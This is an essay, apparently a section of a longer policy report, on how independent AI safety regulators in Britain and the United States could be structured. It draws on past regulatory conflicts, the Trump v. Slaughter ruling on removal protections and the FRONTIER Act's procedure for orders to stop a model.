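Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, seems to want exactly that. Alex Sobel, who chairs its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* inquiry, called in September for a single AI regulator to "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules. But ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* lists the regulator's powers as codes of practice, transparency requirements and sanctions, so "policy" may only mean detailed rules under an Act. If so, the two committees would disagree less than they appear to, as long as ministers or Parliament set the limits.

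Ministers and public bodies have divided this kind of work before. The Chancellor sets Britain's inflation target, and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. In 1987 the inspector at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, to publish the level of risk it considered tolerable. The HSE proposed that nobody living near a hazardous plant should bear a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. The HSE chose that limit itself, but it did so openly, and ministers could have objected.

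### Three ways the roles interfere

A regulator that advises on the law is advising on its own powers and budget. If a minister asks whether existing law covers a new kind of AI agent, the regulator may gain a larger remit by answering "no". Its staff may honestly believe that answer, since they see the cases in which the law failed and rarely see the products that companies abandoned because of it. But UK AISI already has a similar interest without any powers, because warnings about AI help to justify its budget. Agencies also turn down powers, as when J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades.

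Advisers may also tell ministers what they think ministers want to hear. In 1988 the British government asked a group led by the zoologist Richard Southwood whether BSE, or mad cow disease, threatened people. The agriculture ministry, which received the advice, was responsible for the farming industry as well as food safety. Southwood later said that the group had considered a general ban on cattle brains in food but thought the ministry would never accept it. The advisers softened their advice without being asked to, and ministers announced such a ban anyway about four months after the group reported.

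An AI body with enforcement powers might feel this pressure more than one without them. It would have more to lose by embarrassing ministers, because it would need their support in disputes with some of the world's richest companies. It would also be a problem if a minister had already promised to stop a model, because the testers would know which result the minister wanted.

A body may also soften enforcement to protect a policy it recommended. Suppose UK AISI advises that developers' own tests are reliable enough for light regulation, and Parliament legislates on that basis. A year later, the institute's inspectors find that a developer has been hiding bad results. A stop order would also show that the institute's advice was wrong. Because the US Federal Reserve both sets interest rates and supervises banks, critics asked after the financial crisis whether it would play down bank problems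 that revealed its own policy mistakes, as Christopher Carrigan recounts in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). Conversely, officials who have warned against a product may find it hard to judge it fairly, a problem known in American law as prejudgment.

### What enforcers can tell ministers

Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and Paul Volcker, a former chair, told Congress in 2010 that supervising banks helped the central bank do its other work. They said it provided data for setting interest rates and helped the Federal Reserve decide when to lend to banks in trouble. Congress kept supervision at the Federal Reserve and created a vice chair to give it more weight. Congress moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which sits inside the Federal Reserve but does not answer to its board.

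In 1998 Britain separated bank supervision from the Bank of England and gave it to a new regulator. When customers rushed to withdraw their money from the lender Northern Rock in 2007, the Bank, the regulator and the Treasury had to act together, and MPs who investigated said that nobody was clearly in charge. Parliament returned supervision to the Bank in 2013.

People who enforce a rule learn how companies get around it, how long a test takes, and which demands are impossible. Officials who had spent a few years enforcing rules on safeguards would probably not have demanded unbreakable guardrails from Anthropic, as the White House at first did in June. A separate adviser could interview the enforcers, but would learn less than by enforcing the rules itself.

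The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the best British example of a body that advises ministers while regulating companies. It drafts safety regulations for ministers, runs a laboratory, inspects workplaces and can order dangerous work to stop. Ministers have the final say on the regulations, and courts impose the fines.

### Nuclear power: the Atomic Energy Commission

The usual warning against combining roles is based on agencies that had to both promote and police an industry. In 1954 the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a major reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s put the worst case at 45,000 deaths, and the commission kept it from the public until 1973. The division that developed reactors also controlled most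 of the safety research, and its director gave developing a new type of reactor priority over studying accidents in existing ones.

The commission had tried to deal with the conflict internally. In 1961 it stopped having its safety regulators report to the manager who ran the promotional work, but the same commissioners still oversaw both. Congress went further with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency. Most of the regulators kept their jobs and worked much as they had before. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

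One limit of the nuclear comparison is that private companies are developing AI, whereas government laboratories developed early nuclear technology, as a peer pointed out in a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). The Atomic Energy Commission was judging reactors that its own laboratories had helped to design. UK AISI has no frontier model of its own, so it does not have that conflict of interest.

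### Offshore oil: the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, sold leases for offshore drilling, collected the government's share of the revenue, and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and spilling nearly five million barrels of oil. AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) reports that in 2008 the department's inspector general found that the service's employees had accepted gifts from, and had sex with, staff of the energy companies they regulated. The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, said the service's missions conflicted, and by October 2011 the department had given each to a separate office.

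Carrigan's (2012) dissertation, *Structured to Fail*, found that this explanation fits the facts badly, at least for revenue. Most of the revenue staff worked in Colorado, over a thousand miles from the Gulf, and had different skills and computer systems from the safety staff. If the service had sacrificed safety to collect money, it should have been good at collecting money, but for years Congress and government auditors criticised mainly its revenue collection. Critics also blamed Congress for letting the service keep some of the rent that companies paid on leases. That rent came only from leases that were not yet producing oil, so inspectors who delayed drilling would have protected the service's income.

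The conflict between leasing and inspection is harder to dismiss, because the same regional offices did both. Even there, Carrigan found that politicians did much to set the service's priorities. Regulation was a main topic of more than 20 congressional hearings in the service's first 13 years, but an important topic of only one in the next 15. In 1995 Congress offered companies financial relief to drill in deep water. The Clinton administration gave awards to the service for cooperating with the industry.

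The service was itself created to fix problems caused by separation. Before 1982 one agency handled offshore leasing and another supervised the drilling, and they duplicated some tasks and neglected others. In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would recombine leasing and safety in a Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection will stay separate (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*). The industry's trade association told AP that two overlapping agencies caused delays and inconsistencies. Senior Democrats asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*), but the department completed its decision in July (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026) notes that Congress has also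 ordered 30 lease sales in the Gulf, so the new agency will begin with a target for selling leases.

### Aviation: the 1996 change

In 1958 Congress told the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of being too lenient with a fast-growing airline. That October Congress made safety the agency's highest priority.

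Congress removed only part of the FAA's duty to promote aviation, though people often describe this as the end of that duty. It replaced the duty to encourage air commerce with one to encourage the safety of air commerce. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) quotes the 2000 edition of the statute, which still directed the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not mean to change how the FAA was organised or what it did.

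Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee then found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The earlier change to the FAA's mission had not given those experts the power to prevent this.

### Whether agencies with several purposes do worse

Disasters are a poor sample, because nobody investigates the structure of an agency that has not had one. Carrigan therefore used the scores that the White House budget office gave nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008, based partly on whether the programme met its goals. Carrigan combined the goal scores of 1,062 programmes into one score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more money. An agency counted as having several purposes if it ran both regulatory and other programmes.

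| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about nine points lower than all the others combined, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The gap stayed about the same when Carrigan controlled for an agency's budget and either its political leaning or its parent department. The mixed agencies were also about equally weak at regulating (49.0) and at their other work (48.2). This does not fit the usual account, in which an agency does well at its other work at the expense of regulation.

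Unclear goals explain only about a seventh of the gap. In federal staff surveys, 29% of people at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against about 32% elsewhere. Carrigan attributes much of the rest of the gap to problems with coordination. Staff with conflicting goals may still need each other's information, and separating them to keep those goals apart makes it harder to share. Dividing the work between agencies can therefore turn out worse than combining it.

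The scores have weaknesses. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. The budget office under President George W. Bush gave noticeably higher marks to agencies with a conservative reputation. The Cato Institute's review of the book points out that a regulator that efficiently ruined an industry might score well. The comparison also cannot prove that mixing jobs causes poor performance, since politicians may give mixed jobs to agencies that already face the hardest problems.

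Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes did worse largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. An AI safety body that advises ministers and orders developers to stop is helping one group and restraining another. If it also had to help AI developers grow, it would be supporting and restraining the same companies, the conflict Carrigan found most harmful.

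A regulator's behavior depends on more than its structure. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior*, a study of the annual reports of three American bank regulators from the 1960s to 2006, found that their attention to consumer protection rose and fell with politics, financial crises and their own history. An AI regulator could likewise pay less attention to safety during a boom, even if its statute were well designed.

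### The goals that agencies neglect

Eric Biber, a law professor, argues that an agency can neglect part of its job even if its staff are honest and no company has influenced them. Because Congress rewards results it can see, an agency will work hardest on goals that are easy to measure and neglect hard-to-measure goals that conflict with them. His main example is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and protect wildlife. Logs are much easier to count than rare animals, which are hard to find.

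Testing a model for a possible stop order also produces information for ministers, so the testing and advisory jobs mostly reinforce each other. Policy advice is more vulnerable to neglect, because a regulator can count its inspections and the cases it wins but cannot easily measure the value of a warning about a risk five years away. If UK AISI gained enforcement powers, its best people might drift towards current cases, and ministers would lose some of the long-range advice they now get.

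Biber doubts that splitting agencies is often the answer, because many goals are too closely connected to separate. Lee (2019) warns that giving an agency one overriding mission encourages selective attention. Biber describes how a second agency could instead comment on the first agency's decisions or have the power to block them. The power to block is more effective but brings more delay and litigation. Hiring specialists also helps. After a 1970 law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects, some hired biologists and other specialists, who gradually changed how their colleagues thought.

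### Promoting AI as well as making it safe

Biber's theory applies directly to a body that must both promote the use of AI and keep it safe. Ministers can count the companies that adopt AI and the money investors bring in, but not the disasters that did not happen. Even a conscientious director would be under constant pressure to increase adoption and investment.

The EU's AI Office is in the department that promotes Europe's digital industries, and South Korea's science minister oversees the country's AI safety institute while also promoting its AI industry. Japan's nuclear safety regulator likewise belonged to the ministry that promoted the nuclear industry. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan moved nuclear safety to the environment ministry.

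CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to help American companies sell things. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, writing in Persuasion, doubts that the government should add AI regulation to a body such as Commerce. He points to Congress's mistake of having the Interstate Commerce Commission, an agency designed for railways, regulate trucking. Carrigan's work gives another reason for doubt, because Commerce would have to help and restrain the same companies.

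UK AISI left the department responsible for Britain's technology industry in July, which should reduce the conflict. But the business committee also hopes that Britain's expertise in testing will make it a leading exporter of AI assurance, the work of checking that AI systems are safe. If ministers made UK AISI responsible for those exports, its staff would have a reason not to upset developers who might buy British testing. That conflict would be closer to the Minerals Management Service's than to the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the institute would be helping companies sell a service rather than defending a technology of its own.

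A new British regulator could also acquire a growth goal even if the law creating it did not include one. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires many regulators to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth, and ministers can add others to the list by order. The duty is weaker than an instruction to promote AI, but a developer could cite it when arguing against a stop order. An AI Act could prevent that by exempting decisions about dangerous models from the growth duty.

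## Who can appoint, dismiss, direct and fund the body

Politicians can influence an AI safety body without changing its legal duties. They can choose a head who agrees with them, dismiss one who doesn't, tell staff to leave a company alone, or cut the budget. One standard way for legislatures to make this harder is to set fixed terms, which can keep officials in post after the government that chose them has left office. Another is for-cause removal protection, which lets a president or minister dismiss an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. Some laws also require a board with members from more than one party, fund the body without a yearly vote, or stop ministers from directing it in individual cases.

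The FTC had several of these protections. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, at most three of them from one party, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The other protections depended on this removal rule, because a president who can dismiss commissioners at will can end any term early, or fire everyone from the other party and leave their seats empty.

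### Two advisory bodies without protection

CAISI has none of these protections. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead it, four days after he started. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department removed CAISI's testing agreements from its website, and in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments. As a result, when Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline that month, the public could not compare the order with anything the government's testers had found.

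None of this appears to have broken any law. CAISI's head has no fixed term, and no statute requires the office to publish anything. Its staff continued testing, and there is no public sign that anyone told them to change a result, though outsiders would have difficulty detecting this now that the reports are secret. Job protection might have kept Burns in the post, but only a legal duty to publish would have kept the reports public.

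The Cyber Safety Review Board fared worse. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to study major hacking incidents much as accident investigators study air crashes. Its members came from government and industry, and it had no power to punish companies or compel evidence. In 2024 it blamed a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. It then began investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the board's. The investigation stopped before the board could report.

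A body that only gathers and publishes facts is still exposed to politics, even though it has no power over companies. The executive branch created both bodies and could reverse that decision. Congress could make a body more secure by statute, but since June 2026 it can protect far fewer officials than before.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). That case arose after President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner. The justices ruled unanimously that Congress could forbid such a firing, because they thought the commission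 helped Congress and the courts and exercised none of the president's own power.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must make sure that officials carry out the laws. In his view, the president cannot do this alone and cannot fairly answer for people he cannot dismiss. Roberts relied on the debates of 1789, when the First Congress set up the first departments and accepted that the president could remove their heads. He also cited *Myers v. United States* (1926), about a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, whom President Wilson had fired without the Senate's consent.

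Roberts rejected the justices' 1935 description of the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. In his view, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. His examples from the FTC's work were making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing companies in court.

An AI regulator that issued stop orders would plainly be enforcing a law against private parties. Since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), which concerned the head of the consumer finance agency, Congress has been unable to protect the single director of such a regulator from dismissal at will. Congress could have tried to protect the leaders of a multi-member commission until June, when the Supreme Court struck down limits on removing FTC members. Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an obvious model for an AI regulator, among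 the agencies that will now probably come under the president's control. CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling* put the number of multi-member agencies with similar protection at more than two dozen.

Congress could still write the protection into an AI bill, but that might backfire. In earlier cases the justices struck down the unlawful protection and left the agency's powers in place. If they did the same here, the president would control a powerful regulator that Congress had meant to make independent. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, worried about this. "The ability to judge disputes in-house remains," he wrote, "but now the house is white."

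The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality* (2026) suggests that some agencies might also lose their powers if Congress would never have created them without independence. A new AI law could settle the point by ending the body's power to issue stop orders if a court strikes down its protection from dismissal. Developers would then have a strong reason to challenge that protection in court.

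### The Federal Reserve exception

The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In August 2025 a housing official accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of claiming two homes at once as her main residence on mortgage documents. Trump demanded that she resign and sent a letter firing her five days later. On the same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that she could stay in office while her lawsuit continues.

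Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". Roberts held that judges can review whether there is a cause, and that the cause must show real unfitness for the job, not just a wish for a more agreeable replacement. An official with a fixed term and this protection must also get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline to respond by, and a social media post does not meet that standard. The justices did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and Trump can try again to remove her with a proper procedure.

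Roberts justified the exception on historical grounds. The founders feared political manipulation of money, and Congress kept the first two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, largely outside the president's control. An AI safety body has no comparable history. Congress could not safely avoid this problem by having the Federal Reserve regulate AI, because Roberts declined in a footnote to endorse new regulatory powers for it that are remote from monetary policy.

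### Whether a testing body could keep its protection

*Slaughter* left an opening for bodies that do not enforce anything. Roberts wrote that *Humphrey's Executor* survives on one point, that an agency with no executive power at all need not fall under the removal rule. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. That phrase comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. Justice Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, but it had five votes.

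Suppose Congress set up an institute that tests models by agreement with developers and publishes the results, and protected its director from dismissal. The director would have a respectable argument for keeping that protection. That argument would disappear if Congress later let the institute order a model off the market. Lawmakers may not have considered that the president could then fire the person in charge of the tests as well as the person who signs the orders, and that one director might do both jobs.

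How much the body would lose depends on whom it serves. *Buckley* was about powers that help Congress. CAISI tests for the Commerce Department and the White House, and Roberts wrote that Congress may not foist independent agencies on the president. Congress therefore probably could not protect a director who advised the president from dismissal. Sotomayor also expected the Chemical Safety Board to come under presidential control, although it investigates accidents and cannot fine anybody. Dissenters sometimes read a ruling more broadly than its supporters do, but in May 2025 Trump had already dismissed the vice chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which also mainly investigates the causes of accidents.

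A power to compel access makes the position worse, because demanding a model's weights under threat of a penalty looks much more like enforcing a law against a private party than voluntary testing does.

An AI testing body protected from dismissal by the president would be safest in the legislative branch. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) says the Court's opinion may leave room for agencies there. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is one example. Its head has a 15-year term, and only Congress can start the process of removing him. For that reason the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that he may not carry out laws, so a similar AI office could not issue stop orders. Congress could also defund such an office. The Office of Technology Assessment advised lawmakers on science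 from 1972 until 1995, when a new majority stopped funding it.

One pending case may show how much executive work a body linked to Congress can do before its head loses protection from dismissal by the president. Shira Perlmutter runs the Copyright Office, a part of the Library of Congress that advises Congress but also registers copyrights. In May 2025, a day after the office published a draft report on AI training that was partly unfavourable to developers, Trump dismissed her without giving a reason. CBS News reported that, as of the *Slaughter* decision, the Supreme Court had let her stay in office while the litigation continued.

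CAISI could gain enforcement powers without its head losing any protection from dismissal, because the head has none. A well-designed institute working for Congress would lose that protection if it gained enforcement powers, but no such institute exists yet.

### Judges inside an agency

In a formal hearing on a stop order, an administrative law judge would normally hear the evidence. These judges are agency employees, but an agency may dismiss them only if the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' appeals, finds good cause after a hearing. *Slaughter* did not settle whether that rule is constitutional, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists administrative law judges among the open questions.

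The rule's best support is *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which let Congress protect from dismissal "inferior officers", officials who work under someone other than the president. Sotomayor saw little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to department heads. At the oral argument, the lawyer for the government did not deny that its argument extended to inferior officers. According to Lawfare, a district judge has since had to consider whether *Perkins* is still good law, in a case brought by Mary Comans, a dismissed official.

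Immigration judges have also brought a test case. They work for the Justice Department and have ordinary civil-service protection. Even before *Slaughter*, the two Republicans who made up the Merit Systems Protection Board ruled that this protection interfered with the president's authority. The board limited its ruling to immigration judges, but a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges’ Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* expects the ruling to reach all administrative law judges. The immigration judges have appealed, arguing in their *Corrected Opening Brief* (2026) that Congress may regulate the removal of inferior officers. The Association of Administrative Law Judges (2026) filed a supporting brief in July.

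In the Harrier example, an administrative law judge might find that the engineers had not proved the model dangerous. The director could overrule that finding even under the old rules, but it would stay in the record, and courts reviewing such decisions have had to consider the judge's findings since *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951). A judge who fears dismissal may not make that finding at all. The ban on private talks with investigators would still apply, but it would protect the developer much less.

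Congress could send these disputes to a specialised court outside the agency, like the Tax Court, whose judges have 15-year terms. Roberts left open whether Congress can protect such judges from removal. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) examines whether they can still be independent. While *Slaughter* was pending, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down removal protection at the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to the National Law Review, which is discouraging for agencies that mainly decide cases. Ordinary federal judges, who have life tenure, are the only option that nobody in this litigation disputes.

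### What Congress can still use

The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress still designs agencies and can require them to follow procedures. The president's power to fire officials weakens most of Congress's remaining tools.

| Tool | Available after *Slaughter*? | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Senate approval of the head | Yes | The president can often use an acting head for months |
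| For-cause protection | Not for leaders who issue orders, outside the Federal Reserve; perhaps for advisers to Congress | Courts have not fixed the boundary |
| Mixed-party board | Probably | The president can fire one side and leave the seats empty |
| Quorum or supermajority vote | Probably | Firing members can stop the body from acting at all |
| Money without a yearly vote | Yes | The head can decline to take it |
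| Duty to publish findings | Yes | Officials can delay, or classify the findings |

After Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked the quorum it needed to decide cases for most of that year. A similar loss of quorum at an AI safety body would suit a president who wanted no AI regulation. A supermajority rule also favors inaction, because it makes a stop order harder to issue.

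Funding is similarly insecure. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that Congress may let the consumer finance agency draw its funds from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote, but in February 2025 the agency's acting director, Russell Vought, announced that it would not take its next payment. CAISI lacks even that protection. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write its job into law and authorise $20 million a year, the most that House budget rules allowed, Transformer reported. A draft of a broader bill would authorise $100 million. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote the funds each year.

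Procedural rules may be the strongest remaining protection against political interference in individual cases. A federal appeals court held in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993) that the ban on privately lobbying the people who decide a formal case covers the president and White House staff. If that ruling survives *Slaughter*, a president could fire the head of an AI regulator but could not privately tell them how to decide the case against a particular developer. A court could also set aside an order that the evidence did not support, regardless of who wanted it.

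A law could also require the president to explain a dismissal to Congress in advance. Presidents must already do this before removing inspectors general, the watchdogs inside departments. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without the required notice. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them.

The engineers have somewhat more protection than their director, because ordinary civil servants can appeal against dismissal. That protection does not cover jobs that involve making or advocating policy, and Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands more positions into that category. An engineer who writes risk assessments for ministers or the president could be placed in it too. An AI statute could keep those jobs out by classifying testing as technical work.

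### British arm's-length bodies

Parliament has much more freedom than Congress to protect a regulator's head, because British judges would not strike down an Act that did so. The phrase "arm's length" in Peter Kyle's promise settles little about how independent the body would be. It covers both executive agencies, which remain part of a department under a chief executive who answers to ministers, and bodies with their own board and statute. UK AISI is neither, and ministers can replace its director, hold back its reports or close it. Its staff have the usual safeguards for civil servants, such as appointment on merit.

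Existing Acts contain most of the protections UK AISI might need. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, ministers may give directions to the Climate Change Committee but may not dictate the content of its advice, and they must respond to its progress reports. Both rules would suit UK AISI as an adviser, especially if legislation also required it to publish its findings. The Health and Safety Executive is the closer model for a body that enforces the law. Ministers can direct it on general matters but not on particular enforcement cases.

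Parliament can also take control of a body's budget and top appointment away from ministers. A committee of MPs chaired by the Speaker examines the Electoral Commission's budget. The head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only by a vote of both Houses. Few regulators have such protection, and a government with a majority can repeal it.

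Ministers keep a good deal of influence even over statutory bodies, because they usually choose the chair and set the budget. In January 2025 Marcus Bokkerink left as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority after ministers decided they wanted a regulator more focused on economic growth. He agreed to go, so nobody had to prove that he had done anything wrong. Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, became interim chair.

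Exceptions for national security could matter more. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a minister can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to change a draft code of practice for exceptional reasons such as national security or public safety. A similar clause in an AI Act would let ministers intervene in most important decisions about frontier models, since a model's ability to help with pathogens or hacking is almost by definition a security matter. Parliament could limit the clause to general policy and require ministers to publish any direction, with secret details removed.

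### Independence and elected control

Roberts and Sotomayor disagreed about what makes an agency's power legitimate. Roberts held that voters must know whom to blame when an agency acts badly and must be able to remove that person. He added that agencies independent of the president often become more dependent on Congress. Sotomayor answered that independence kept presidents from using agencies to punish enemies and reward allies. Her concern applies especially to AI, because a handful of companies develop frontier models and their leaders quarrel publicly with politicians.

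A for-cause rule limits the president's influence over a regulator, but not industry's. Gorsuch recalled that Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. If the head of an AI regulator came to serve a developer's interests, the rule would make that person harder to remove. Gorsuch did not think elections were a sufficient safeguard either, and wanted Congress to make the laws and independent courts to decide disputes, which would leave the president with less power to abuse.

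Each side is right about a different part of the work. Politicians should not be able to suppress or rewrite test results, because voters need honest results to judge what politicians did. A stop order also involves a choice about acceptable risk, which the business committee wants to leave to an accountable government, so whoever signs it should answer to voters. But under this division an elected official can ignore a finding that a protected official would have acted on, as Britain's ministers can now do with UK AISI's warnings. Publishing the finding makes it politically harder to ignore, but not impossible.

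Britain could pass one Act that bars ministers from directing the testers and has a minister sign the orders. In the United States, Congress can require the testers to publish their results, but it probably cannot protect their director from dismissal unless the director works for Congress.

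## From a test result to an order to stop a model

The most detailed American plan for stop orders would also have a politician sign them. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced H.R. 9925 in the House on 23 July 2026. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary provisionally suspend a frontier model for up to 45 days, and then suspend it for up to 90 days at a time. One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since rewritten the bill, and any bill not passed by early January expires with the current Congress, so probably nobody will ever receive an order under the July text. That text still shows better than any other American proposal how a test result could become a stop order, because it sets out who must prove what, and by when.

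### What the Secretary has to find

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary must find that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

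Suppose Harrier, the fictional model from the American example, guides an untrained person through making a pathogen. The Secretary would have little trouble meeting the 50-death threshold. The developer's best defence would be an exception for information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The testers would therefore have to show that Harrier gives the recipe and also compare it with a search engine.

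The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the word "imminent" is less restrictive than it seems. A risk is present as soon as Harrier is on sale, even if an attack is years away. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant something more urgent, and a judge might agree. The mining law that lets inspectors clear a dangerous mine is narrower, because its test is whether the harm could happen before anyone can fix the problem.

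The Secretary has to put the facts and main reasons in writing. If the department has published testing methods that bear on the question, the Secretary must also apply them and attach the results. This gives the department an incentive not to publish methods, since the Secretary only has to follow published ones. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule them.

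Referral is the weakest stage. A licensed verifier (a private organisation that the government approves to audit developers) has 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the department, but only the largest developers, roughly five companies, must hire a verifier. Other developers must report serious incidents, but nobody in the department has a duty to pass those reports to the Secretary, and the Secretary has no duty to act on them. The bill also doesn't let the department subpoena developers.

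### Harrier's order, day by day

Suppose Congress passed the July text unchanged, and the Secretary serves a provisional order on Harrier's developer on Monday 1 March 2027. A provisional order needs only a "preliminary determination", without the full written finding or the technical assessment. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk is too imminent. Here the Secretary decides the risk is too imminent, so the order takes effect at once. The developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

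| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
| 4 March | 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 11 March | 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 10 April | 40 | Deadline for holding the hearing and deciding |
| 14 April | 44 | Last safe day for a final order |
| 15 April | 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 13 July | 134 | The final order lapses, if the Secretary signed it on 14 April |
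| 11 October | 224 | One full renewal lapses |

Under the bill, the Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

A developer that ignores the order risks a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Keeping Harrier on sale from 1 March to 12 July, a total of 134 days, could bring penalties of up to $1.34 billion. With one renewal, the maximum would be $2.24 billion. These figures would double if a court treated sales to customers and use by the developer's own staff as separate violations. The bill's top tier starts at revenue of $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so a company of that size could lose more than twice its daily revenue for each day of violation. The Attorney General would have to sue for the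 money, so a jury could hear the case. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

A developer can shorten the timetable by asking for a hearing quickly. If it applies on 2 March, the Secretary has to decide by 1 April, and the provisional order lapses seven days after that decision. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing is decided, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A Secretary who has not decided by 15 April therefore has to let Harrier back on the market.

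The developer can also ask the Secretary to lift the order because it has repaired the safeguards, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Selling the repaired model without asking would risk violating the order. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order covers any modified version of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. These rules would stop a company from evading an order by renaming the model. They would also make the Secretary the first judge of whether a repair worked, while the developer loses money every day.

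At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for suspending a contractor and define it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief. That is probably a lower standard than the "more likely true than not" standard used in formal American hearings. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer. Since the bill does not require a hearing "on the record", the engineers who tested Harrier could probably also help write the decision.

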